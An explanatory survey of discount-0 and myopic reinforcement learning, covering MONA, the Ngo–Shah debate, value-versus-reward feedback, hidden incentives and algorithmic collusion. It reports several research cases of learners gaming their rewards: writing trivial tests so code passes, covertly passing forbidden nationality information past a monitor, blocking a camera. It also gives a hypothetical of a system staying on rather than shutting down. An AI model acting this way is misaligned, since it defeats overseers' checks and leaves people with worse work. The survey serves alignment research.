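The theorem holds for one fixed policy, so redistributed rewards, like a critic for the current policy, allow only one round of improvement at a time. In the earlier two-choice example, where the policy usually picks badly at the second choice, redistribution gives the first action only 0.1, and a discount-0 learner takes the certain 0.5 instead. At the second choice, the better option gives 0.9 and the worse one −0.1. If the learner still visits the second choice occasionally, it learns to choose well there, and recomputing the Q-values then raises the first action's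 reward to 1. With V\* in the reward, the learner would have preferred the first action from the start.

### Step rewards from later success

The same idea applies to language models that solve problems in several steps. Developers can sample continuations to estimate the chance of success before and after a step, as in the earlier test of a critic's estimates, and use the gain as the step's reward. With γ = 1, this is a shaping reward whose potential is the chance of success.

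Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time. In one successful solution, the chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after the first step, drops to 0.375 after the second and reaches 1 after the third. The step rewards are the changes in that chance, 0.25, −0.125 and 0.625, which add up to 0.75. GRPO, with a group average of 0.25, would give all three steps an advantage of 0.75, even though the second made success less likely. Training each step only on its own reward, at discount 0, would discourage the second step because of its effect on the final answer.

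These estimates are noisy. With eight continuations per point and a true chance of one half, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so a drop of 0.125 would be impossible to tell from chance. With 128 continuations, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.06. The estimates also depend on the model that writes the continuations, as in the two-choice example, so a good step that the model can't yet build on gets little reward.

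The reward can be the chance of success after a step or the gain in that chance. At discount 0, both rank the possible next steps the same way, because they differ only by the chance before the step, which is the same for every option. If the learner adds up rewards over the solution, however, using the chance itself rewards padding. Ten steps that leave the chance at 0.5 would earn a total of 5, while the gains would add up to 0. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that don't come from a potential.

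Step rewards of this kind can also teach a discount-0 learner to exploit flaws in the final reward. Suppose a model first writes tests and then a program, and the final reward depends on the program passing those tests. If trivial tests raise the chance of passing from 0.4 to 1, writing them earns an immediate reward of 0.6. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines discount 0 with an overseer's judgement of each action's future usefulness, which replaces h. It requires that this judgement not depend on observed consequences of the action, and notes that this rules out several 2024 methods for generating step-level feedback automatically.

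### One update under two descriptions

Whether a learner has discount 0 can depend on how we describe its training. Suppose developers train a discount-0 learner on the reward r + 0.99h(s′) and replace h with the learner's latest values every 10,000 updates. Its targets, and therefore its updates, are identical to those of ordinary TD at γ = 0.99 with a target network that refreshes every 10,000 updates. The two descriptions differ only in whether they count 0.99h(s′) as reward or as a bootstrapped estimate. With enough refreshes, a change in the exit reward will reach d = 50.

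If the developers never replace h, the learner still acts on the distant rewards included in h but can't learn about new distant rewards. If h is 0, the learner acts only on the next reward. All three learners have a discount of 0, so the discount alone isn't enough to tell how far ahead a learner acts. That also depends on what its reward contains and how often those contents change.

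## Approval feedback as a source of long-range value

In MONA, a discount-0 learner gets its foresight from an overseer instead of a value function h. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published the method in January 2025, and its name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The learner picks the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the task's immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

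If the approval equalled the expected value of the next state under the best policy, the learner would be the one from the previous section with h = V\*, and it would act optimally. If the approval came from an expert's value function, the learner would do at least as well as the expert. A real overseer can only forecast this value, and the forecast must not depend on what happened after the action.

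This restriction is meant to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. MONA targets hacks that need several steps to get the reward. The overseer doesn't have to recognise such a hack, because if the overseer sees no good reason for the first step, that step gets no extra approval, and the reward it would later make possible doesn't count towards that step.

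### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent choosing an action has a "control incentive" on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for that choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state affects the next and all later rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has one only on the action's immediate result, the immediate reward, and the approval. The action still affects later states, but no reward that depends on them counts.

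The theorem doesn't rule out two problems. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater think an action is wiser than it is. Even without an incentive to set up a hack, it may do so by accident, if the first step earns approval for some other reason and a later step exploits the result for its own immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues also show that looking further ahead can bring less reward. In one small problem, a one-step learner ends with a total of 91 and a two-step learner with −91.

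### Tests, code and loans

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In both, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also trained the first step.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. A separate model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt included an instruction to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training.

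After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both learners tried trivial tests during training, so MONA's result isn't explained by a failure to find the hack.

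The reward weights explain why, since the score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Suppose that demanding and trivial tests both score 1 for quality, and that the program passes 60% of the demanding tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for demanding tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way, which gives the model no reason to prefer either kind, so the variety in MONA's tests presumably came from the model's existing habits.

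In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

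MONA scored about 0.4, and the ordinary learner scored well above that. The ordinary learner had learned to pass the forbidden information covertly through its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply, while MONA's did not.

Approval contributed little in either task. In the coding task, it did not depend on coverage, which was what mattered. In the loan task, the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both learners, and the results were much the same when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign in one experiment. These experiments therefore provide good evidence about cutting off later reward, but little evidence about how well an overseer's foresight can replace it.

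### The camera gridworld

The third experiment varied the foresight directly. In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode once it detects a box going in. However, the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps subtract less than 0.5 and the second box always raises the total reward.

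To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives −1 for each box after the first. The simulated overseer's approval was that policy's value function plus random noise. They then varied how many steps ahead the learner optimised, from one step (MONA) to the full episode.

With exact approval, the one-step learner pushed in a single box, while learners with long horizons hacked the task by blocking the camera. Noisier approval made the one-step learner less reliable, so doing the task well took a longer horizon. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack. With no approval, the learner also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. Designers could rely on this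 only if they knew how many steps the hack takes, and in practice they wouldn't.

The horizon results are harder to interpret because lengthening the horizon also changes how often approval counts. The general formula for longer horizons counts approval once, at the end of the window. According to the paper's appendix, however, the gridworld program adds approval to the reward at every step.

A separate test started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this hack in about as many steps as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This supports the claim that MONA changes what training reinforces, because the policy already used the hack at the start, so a failure to discover it can't explain the result.

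### When the approval comes from outcomes

A variation on the loan task gives the most informative result about long-range value. Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision. The reward for that decision replaced a model's rating of the summary as the approval. Although optimisation still covered only one step, the multi-step hack came back, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

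If the approval for an action is the reward recorded when a frozen policy finishes the task, it is a Monte Carlo estimate of Q for that policy. The learner has a discount of 0 and doesn't bootstrap, but its reward includes an estimate of the later reward, even the part that the designers didn't want it to pursue. If they raised the later reward, the approval and the credit for the first step would rise too. If the approval were instead an overseer's forecast, it wouldn't change until the overseer heard about the increase and thought the action would help to obtain it.

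Freezing the second model stops the learner from coordinating with its own later step, but the learner can still learn how the frozen model responds. The ordinary learner also exploited such responses early in training, when a frozen model given its summaries did nearly as well as the learner itself. Later the learner did better than the frozen model, which suggests that its two steps had begun to rely on each other.

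Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | How a hack could still earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Its first step also helps the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer misjudges that one action |
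| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor foresees a high reward and doesn't report that a hack produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The action nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent completes the hack, if the simulation allows it |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | As in ordinary reinforcement learning |

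The frozen-copy experiment belongs in the fourth row. Approval lower in the table predicts the measured reward better, so it also gives more credit for hacking. A prediction market is an awkward middle case because its prices may reflect the hack even when no outcome is observed.

### A test with learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact value function with a learned one. Its comparison figures come from PPO data that Google DeepMind had released, so they confirm the published contrast but don't come from a new training run. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

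The learned approval was the difference between two simple classifiers' predicted probabilities, one of intended behaviour and one of hacking. The best run never hacked either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. A classifier that predicts hacking also needs examples labelled as hacking, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can supply those labels.

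### Is one-step approval just reward in another form?

In 2020, before MONA, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training brings no clear safety benefit. The core of his argument is an equivalence.

Suppose R is a reward function that captures what the designers want. The ideal feedback for a discount-0 learner is then the optimal Q-function of R. Now take any approval function M(s, a), ideal or not, and define the reward

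R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′

M is the optimal Q-function of this reward. If we substitute M into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q\*, the term −γ max M(s′, a′) in the reward cancels the bootstrapped +γ max M(s′, a′), which leaves M(s, a). So for every way of training a learner on one-step approval, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same actions best for a far-sighted learner.

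In the corridor at d = 50, with γ = 0.99, ideal approval is 0.605 for carrying on and 0.3 for leaving. The formula gives carrying on a reward of 0.605 − 0.99 × 0.611 = 0. Leaving ends the episode, so nothing is subtracted and its reward is 0.3. These are the corridor's original rewards.

Ngo concluded from this that the same kinds of thinking succeed under both far-sighted and myopic training. If a far-sighted learner benefits from planning how to reach the exit, so does a one-step learner that has to work out which action has the highest Q\*. Myopic training would also demand a lot of the overseer, who has to know in advance why each action is useful. Programmers could write the reward for winning at Go in a few lines, but nobody could have rated each of AlphaGo's moves at the level it eventually reached.

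Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence assumes the learner can't interfere with its own training. If an action could raise the feedback at a later step, a far-sighted learner would have a reason to take it that a one-step learner wouldn't. Ngo thought a learner was unlikely to find such an action by chance, and considered manipulation of human overseers a more serious concern.

His example of manipulation is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph accurately, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction contains the propaganda, which may sway the overseer. A vague prediction is safer, but an overseer limited to vague predictions couldn't supervise hard tasks, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

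### Where errors in approval go

Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, accepted the equivalence for perfect feedback but replied that real feedback has errors. In his view, a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan score highest, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing game where the agent circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

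The corridor shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. Suppose a side room, ten steps from the state at d = 50, has a spot where the learner can stay indefinitely and mistakenly earns 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 1 at that spot and 0.90 from the state at d = 50. That is more than the exit's 0.605, so a far-sighted learner goes to the side room and stays. Now suppose instead that the learner is trained on approval that is correct everywhere except that the overseer overrates staying in that spot by 0.01. A learner that starts there will stay, but a learner in the corridor will continue to the exit, because one-step training doesn't carry the error back to the approval for entering the room, which is still correct.

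The overseer might still spread value backward in their own head, even if the learner's updates don't. An overseer who believes that staying in the spot is worth 1, and who forecasts consistently, will rate going to the room at 0.90 and send the learner there. If any approval or any reward can be off by up to ε, the worst-case bound on the loss is 2ε/(1−γ) for both, by the reasoning behind Singh and Yee's bound. Shah's reply therefore depends on errors in approval being fairly independent.

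Ngo and Shah ended up close to this position. Ngo expected that an overseer good enough to train a capable agent would have to predict outcomes and rate them, so all the approvals would share the same mistakes. Shah thought people often judge actions by habits and rules without estimating consequences, and can object to a bad step directly. He also expected the overseer to be stronger than the agent, for example because several AI systems help it or argue both sides in front of it. The agent could still find strategies that surprise people, but only ones its overseer could have come up with.

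They agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, and Shah didn't count myopic thinking among its main benefits.

MONA's experiments are consistent with the equivalence, because Ngo compared ideal approval with the reward it is equivalent to, while Farquhar and colleagues held a flawed set of rewards fixed and changed only how far back training carried them. Their frozen-copy experiment comes closest to Ngo's case, since its approval estimates the value of the flawed reward itself, and there the one-step learner behaved like the far-sighted one. Ngo also discussed a related compromise, in which the overseer watches the whole episode and then rates each action. He expected it to make agents more capable and easier to train, but also more open to manipulation.

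### Feedback that mistakes value for reward

Approval is a kind of value, so it matters how a learner uses it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a system learns a reward function from human judgements that partly reflect value. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may only want to be healthy, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

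Their central example has three states. From the common state, an attempt to move reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε. The instrumental state has a reward of −1, and from there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle lasts 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst average possible. The table gives each state's value under the best policy, measured relative to the instrumental state.

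| State | True reward | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | −16.8 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 0 |
| Goal | 20 | 2.1 |

The instrumental state is nearly as valuable as the goal, because the goal is one step away. If a far-sighted learner receives these values as its rewards, it gets 0 per step by staying in the instrumental state and averages about −14.7 by cycling, since it then spends most of its time in the common state. It therefore stays in the instrumental state and earns −1 per step in true reward.

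Suppose the learned reward is (1−β) times the true reward plus β times the value. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any positive β, however small, the learner stays in the instrumental state forever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, β has to exceed about 0.13, but with M = 200 and ε = 1/150, about 0.012 is enough. A task is this sensitive when it has a high reward that the agent can't collect often and an easily revisited state with high value but low reward.

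A discount-0 learner does well with the same feedback, which is correct as approval but disastrous as a reward to add up over time. If the learner's reward for an action is the value of the state it reaches, then in the instrumental state it moves on, because the goal is worth 2.1 and staying is worth 0. In the common state it also tries to move, so it follows the best policy.

A reward learned from human feedback can contain value. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the system fits a reward function assuming they prefer the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. This has the same form as an n-step return, with the person's expectations as the bootstrapped part. Under this assumption, if each comparison is between two single steps from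 the same state and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, a far-sighted learner trained on that reward gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

The theorems concern one small problem, but they resemble an earlier result in the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top rung, where the learned reward was high. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that if people want a system to shut itself down, and its learned reward gives some credit for steps towards shutdown, the system may get the most reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

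Feedback could also reflect an action's advantage under the best policy. This is safer in principle, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. Even a far-sighted learner therefore can't gain by going in circles, and its best policies stay the same. But W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that learned approximations to the advantage gave poor results in a set of episodic tasks. Overestimated advantages could explain this, since even a slightly positive reward for a harmless loop makes the loop worth repeating.

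### How far ahead to add up human feedback

People who train agents by hand produce such loops simply by being encouraging, even when they aren't confused about value. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill gave more positive reward than negative. A loop of actions that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, which can easily exceed the reward for reaching the goal and ending the episode. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

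To test it, they trained learners with different discount factors on models of the rewards that 19 people gave in the car task. At γ = 1, all 19 learners performed as badly as the task allowed, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Poor optimisation didn't cause these failures, since all 19 learners collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, while doing the task worse.

The trainers had originally worked with a learner at γ = 0, which may have led them to reward each action without considering what followed. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment on a grid, where people trained learners that already used the discount factor under test. Heavy discounting worked better there too. Earlier projects had all discounted human reward unusually heavily, though apparently no one had noticed the pattern. Even the project with γ = 0.99 used steps of 5 milliseconds,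 so a reward one second away had a weight of only 0.13.

At γ = 0, a model of human reward is also an action-value function, so the learner picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If trainers reward actions for their expected consequences, the learner acts on the trainers' foresight, as in MONA. But this feedback specifies a policy, not a goal. If someone blocks the usual route, a far-sighted learner rewarded for reaching the goal can look for another, while the one-step learner has to wait for new feedback.

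Heavy discounting isn't always necessary. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, changed simple tasks so that they continued after the agent reached the goal. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off positive rewards, and learners with little discounting succeeded in several studies with human trainers. The problem returned even in continuing tasks when the learner updated states near its current position more often than distant ones, as learners in large environments usually must.

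## Far-sighted behaviour at discount zero without bootstrapping

A learner trained on approval can act on long-range value at discount 0 because its reward includes someone's forecast. Other learners give up immediate reward for a later gain even though their targets include no forecast, value function or later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a small test that detects such learners.

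### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this action and the one before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is better than defecting for any γ above 0.5. At γ = 0, the agent should always defect. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The agent doesn't observe its previous action.

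Plain REINFORCE, which makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, almost always learned to defect at γ = 0. Under a given policy, the probability that the previous action was cooperative doesn't depend on the agent's current action. The previous action therefore shifts the average reward for cooperating and defecting by the same amount, and defecting still earns 0.5 more on average.

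### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning with γ = 0, acting at random a tenth of the time, kept cooperating on 80 to 90% of steps in three of five runs. In a larger set that included these five, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps still showed the effect. Krueger and colleagues started the learner in the state that follows cooperation and gave it one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row, for a reward of −0.5. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

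Each Q-value here is a plain average of all the rewards that have followed an action. Suppose that the greedy action has been "cooperate" half the time and "defect" the other half, in long periods. Because half of the random actions match the greedy one, the agent takes the greedy action on 95% of steps. So 95% of all cooperative actions come from cooperative periods, where the previous action was cooperative 95% of the time. The other 5% come from defecting periods, where it was cooperative 5% of the time. Altogether, 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cooperative actions follow cooperation, but only 9.5% of defections do. The averages are then

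Q(cooperate) = 0.905 × 0 + 0.095 × (−1) = −0.095

Q(defect) = 0.095 × 0.5 + 0.905 × (−0.5) = −0.405

| Data in the average | Q(cooperate) | Q(defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative periods only | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defecting periods only | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.095 | −0.405 |

In both kinds of period, defecting is better by 0.5. When the data from both are pooled, cooperating looks better by 0.31, because the learner mostly cooperated in periods when its previous action had already earned it a good reward.

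The estimates don't stay that far apart. While the learner is cooperating, its occasional defections earn 0.5 each and raise Q(defect) until it overtakes Q(cooperate). The learner then defects repeatedly, receiving −0.5 each time, until Q(defect) falls back and cooperation resumes. When the two estimates are equal, both must equal the average reward over all steps, which is −(1−c)/2 if the learner cooperates on a fraction c of them. Krueger and colleagues report that both hovered around −0.07 in the cooperative runs, which corresponds to c = 0.86 and is consistent with the behaviour they observed.

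The same arithmetic may explain why the start matters. With long periods, cooperating has the higher average only if it makes up between about 11% and 89% of the actions so far. A learner that defects from the beginning cooperates on 5% of steps, so it never reaches that range.

No target includes a future reward, yet the learner's preference can depend on one. If cooperating added 2 to the next reward instead of 1, the pooled Q(cooperate) would rise by 0.905 and Q(defect) by only 0.095. The earlier test of value reach avoids this false positive by holding the policy fixed, so both estimates rise equally.

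### Selection by an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also added an outer loop, population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners in parallel and selects among them. After every T steps, PBT overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, then randomly changes the learning rates. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. The learners still used REINFORCE at γ = 0, but many now cooperated, especially with large populations and short intervals.

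This happened even at T = 1, when the outer loop sees only one reward per learner. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so consistent cooperators score 0 and consistent defectors −0.5. Krueger and colleagues give the start of an example with five learners and no training inside the loop. All five cooperate until the first switches to defecting. Continued for a few more steps, it goes like this:

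| Step | Rewards of the five learners | What PBT copies | Defectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | first onto second | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | second onto first | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | a cooperator onto second | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5, −1, 0, 0, 0 | a cooperator onto second | 1 |
| 5 | −0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | a cooperator onto first | 0 |

Defecting pays once in each environment and then costs the learner its place.

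An outer loop can also include later rewards directly in its objective. When Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the sum of the last T rewards, cooperation appeared only for T above 1. The inner learner's discount was still 0, but the training process as a whole optimised reward over T steps.

PBT had a similar effect in supervised learning. A predictor had to forecast two random numbers that both average 0, so the best forecast for each was 0. But forecasting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first number exactly 0 on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error, but it lowers the total error over time if the first number's variance is large enough. Predictors given ordinary training did not exploit this, while those trained with PBT and a large population often did.

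### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each of N learners to a different one of N copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of states on average, and defectors score 0.5 more.

With swapping, both tests gave results close to those without an outer loop, although cooperation was still as high as 20% with 10 learners and T = 1. In the Q-learning runs, no learner cooperated more than half the time.

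Context swapping failed in a third experiment, a simulated news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. Adding PBT made it more accurate, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this drift, and it made learning worse without PBT. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge as their users change, so the best behaviour in one copy may be wrong in another.

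### The same correlation between competitors

Economists have found related effects in pricing algorithms, whose apparent restraint can look like a far-sighted agreement to keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studied two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma without remembering past moves. They often cooperated in irregular cycles, because both tended to switch actions at about the same time. In the theory, which assumes very small updates and identical starting values, the amount of cooperation doesn't depend on the discount factor. With no states, the bootstrapped term γ max Q is the same for both actions, so it can't credit either one with later rewards.

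The discount can still matter by changing how quickly estimates adjust. In simulations from *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024), lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation unless the gains from cooperating were high. The estimate for an action that the learner keeps choosing adjusts at a rate of α(1−γ), like that of a single state that leads back to itself. At α = 0.05, this rate is 0.0005 for a discount of 0.99 and 0.0495 for a discount of 0.01. Bootstrapping here prolongs the correlation effect without carrying any long-range value. Xu and Zhao proved that only mutual defection is stable in the long run if exploration is rare but never stops. If each learner also updates the action it didn't take, using what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual move, cooperation can't persist even without exploration.

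The effect can occur without Q-values. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analysed firms that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charge whatever maximises immediate profit. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 10 − 2p + p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. If both firms respond correctly to each other, they charge 3.33. But if their prices have moved together, each firm estimates that its sales fall by only 1 unit per unit increase in price, and both charge the monopoly price of 5. Baek and colleagues proved that this correlation can develop and persist even when the firms' initial price experiments are independent.

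Breaking the correlation should therefore lower prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that this kind of collusion between stateless algorithms depends heavily on whether they update at the same time. Algorithms that could respond to a rival's current price colluded much more robustly, through rewards and punishments.

### Imitation, simple goals and newer experiments

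Imitation can also produce far-sighted behaviour, and this route is well supported. A model that learns to predict each action of a far-sighted person can reproduce that person's plans without any reward. The robot policies trained on demonstrations in the earlier fine-tuning experiments worked this way, since imitation training scored their actions by comparison with the demonstrator's, not by later outcomes. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that thinking about the future can help a language model predict the present, for example when it has to work out a strong player's next chess move. It is a conjecture that a language model fine-tuned on a short-term task might slip into imitating a character with long-term aims.

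The 2020 tests give direct evidence for outer-loop selection. Developers who train many versions and keep the best also run an outer loop, but it is much weaker, and whether it selects for far-sighted behaviour is an open question. A third proposal is that training favours long-term goals because they are simpler. For example, "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until midnight" because it needs no end date. This argument is about what is easy for networks to learn, and no experiment supports it yet.

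More recently, Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on repeated choices between three options with unknown chances of reward. Trying an uncertain option can reduce reward now but increase it later. The model still explored when the discount between episodes was 0, with no appreciable loss of performance. In a gridworld, though, it scored 0.41 at discount 0 and 0.67 at a higher discount, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. Performance collapsed when the model had too little memory or when the task changed after almost every episode.

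Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's estimates vary with the details of its recent history. Choosing the highest estimate would then work like Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess at each option's value and picks the option with the highest guess. They haven't established this mechanism. If they are right, the network explores because its estimates vary, and the later benefit of exploring plays no part.

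Training on a short-horizon objective can also produce short-sighted behaviour, as expected. *Agentic In-Context Learning (2026)* compared transformers trained on different rewards for gathering information. Those trained on one-step rewards behaved most like a policy that looks one step ahead, while those trained on final outcomes behaved most like a full long-range planner.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the researchers behind the 2020 tests, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on language models. The more straightforward version would fine-tune a model in the game with γ = 0 and see whether it cooperates. The researcher would regard cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and would be particularly concerned if imitation of goal-directed behaviour in its training text didn't seem to explain the result. In the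 other version, the tester would state the goal in a prompt, but a failure would be hard to interpret because it might depend on the wording. The proposal reports no results.

### Telling the causes apart

Three changes to the training help to separate these causes.

The first test is to remove the bootstrapped term by setting γ to 0 and keeping everything else the same. If the agent still cooperates, bootstrapping isn't necessary for the behaviour. If it stops, bootstrapping mattered, but perhaps only because it slowed the estimates down, as in Xu and Zhao's simulations.

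The second is to remove the outer loop by training a single learner with fixed settings and reporting every run. Cooperation that came from selection should then disappear, but the Q-learning effect should remain.

The third check is to randomise the state, so that a coin toss decides whether the game treats the previous action as cooperative. The average rewards become −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and a γ = 0 Q-learner has no misleading correlation to learn from. But the coin toss also removes the later benefit of cooperating, so it would stop a bootstrapping learner from cooperating too. The check is therefore evidence of correlation only after the first two have ruled out the other causes.

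Showing the learner its previous action avoids that problem, because a table can then hold separate values for each state. In both states, defecting is better by 0.5 at γ = 0, but cooperating is better by 0.49 at γ = 0.99 because the bootstrapped term now differs between the actions. These checks need a freshly initialised learner and a reward that doesn't include forecasts, since values kept from earlier training or approval based on long-term consequences could produce the same behaviour.
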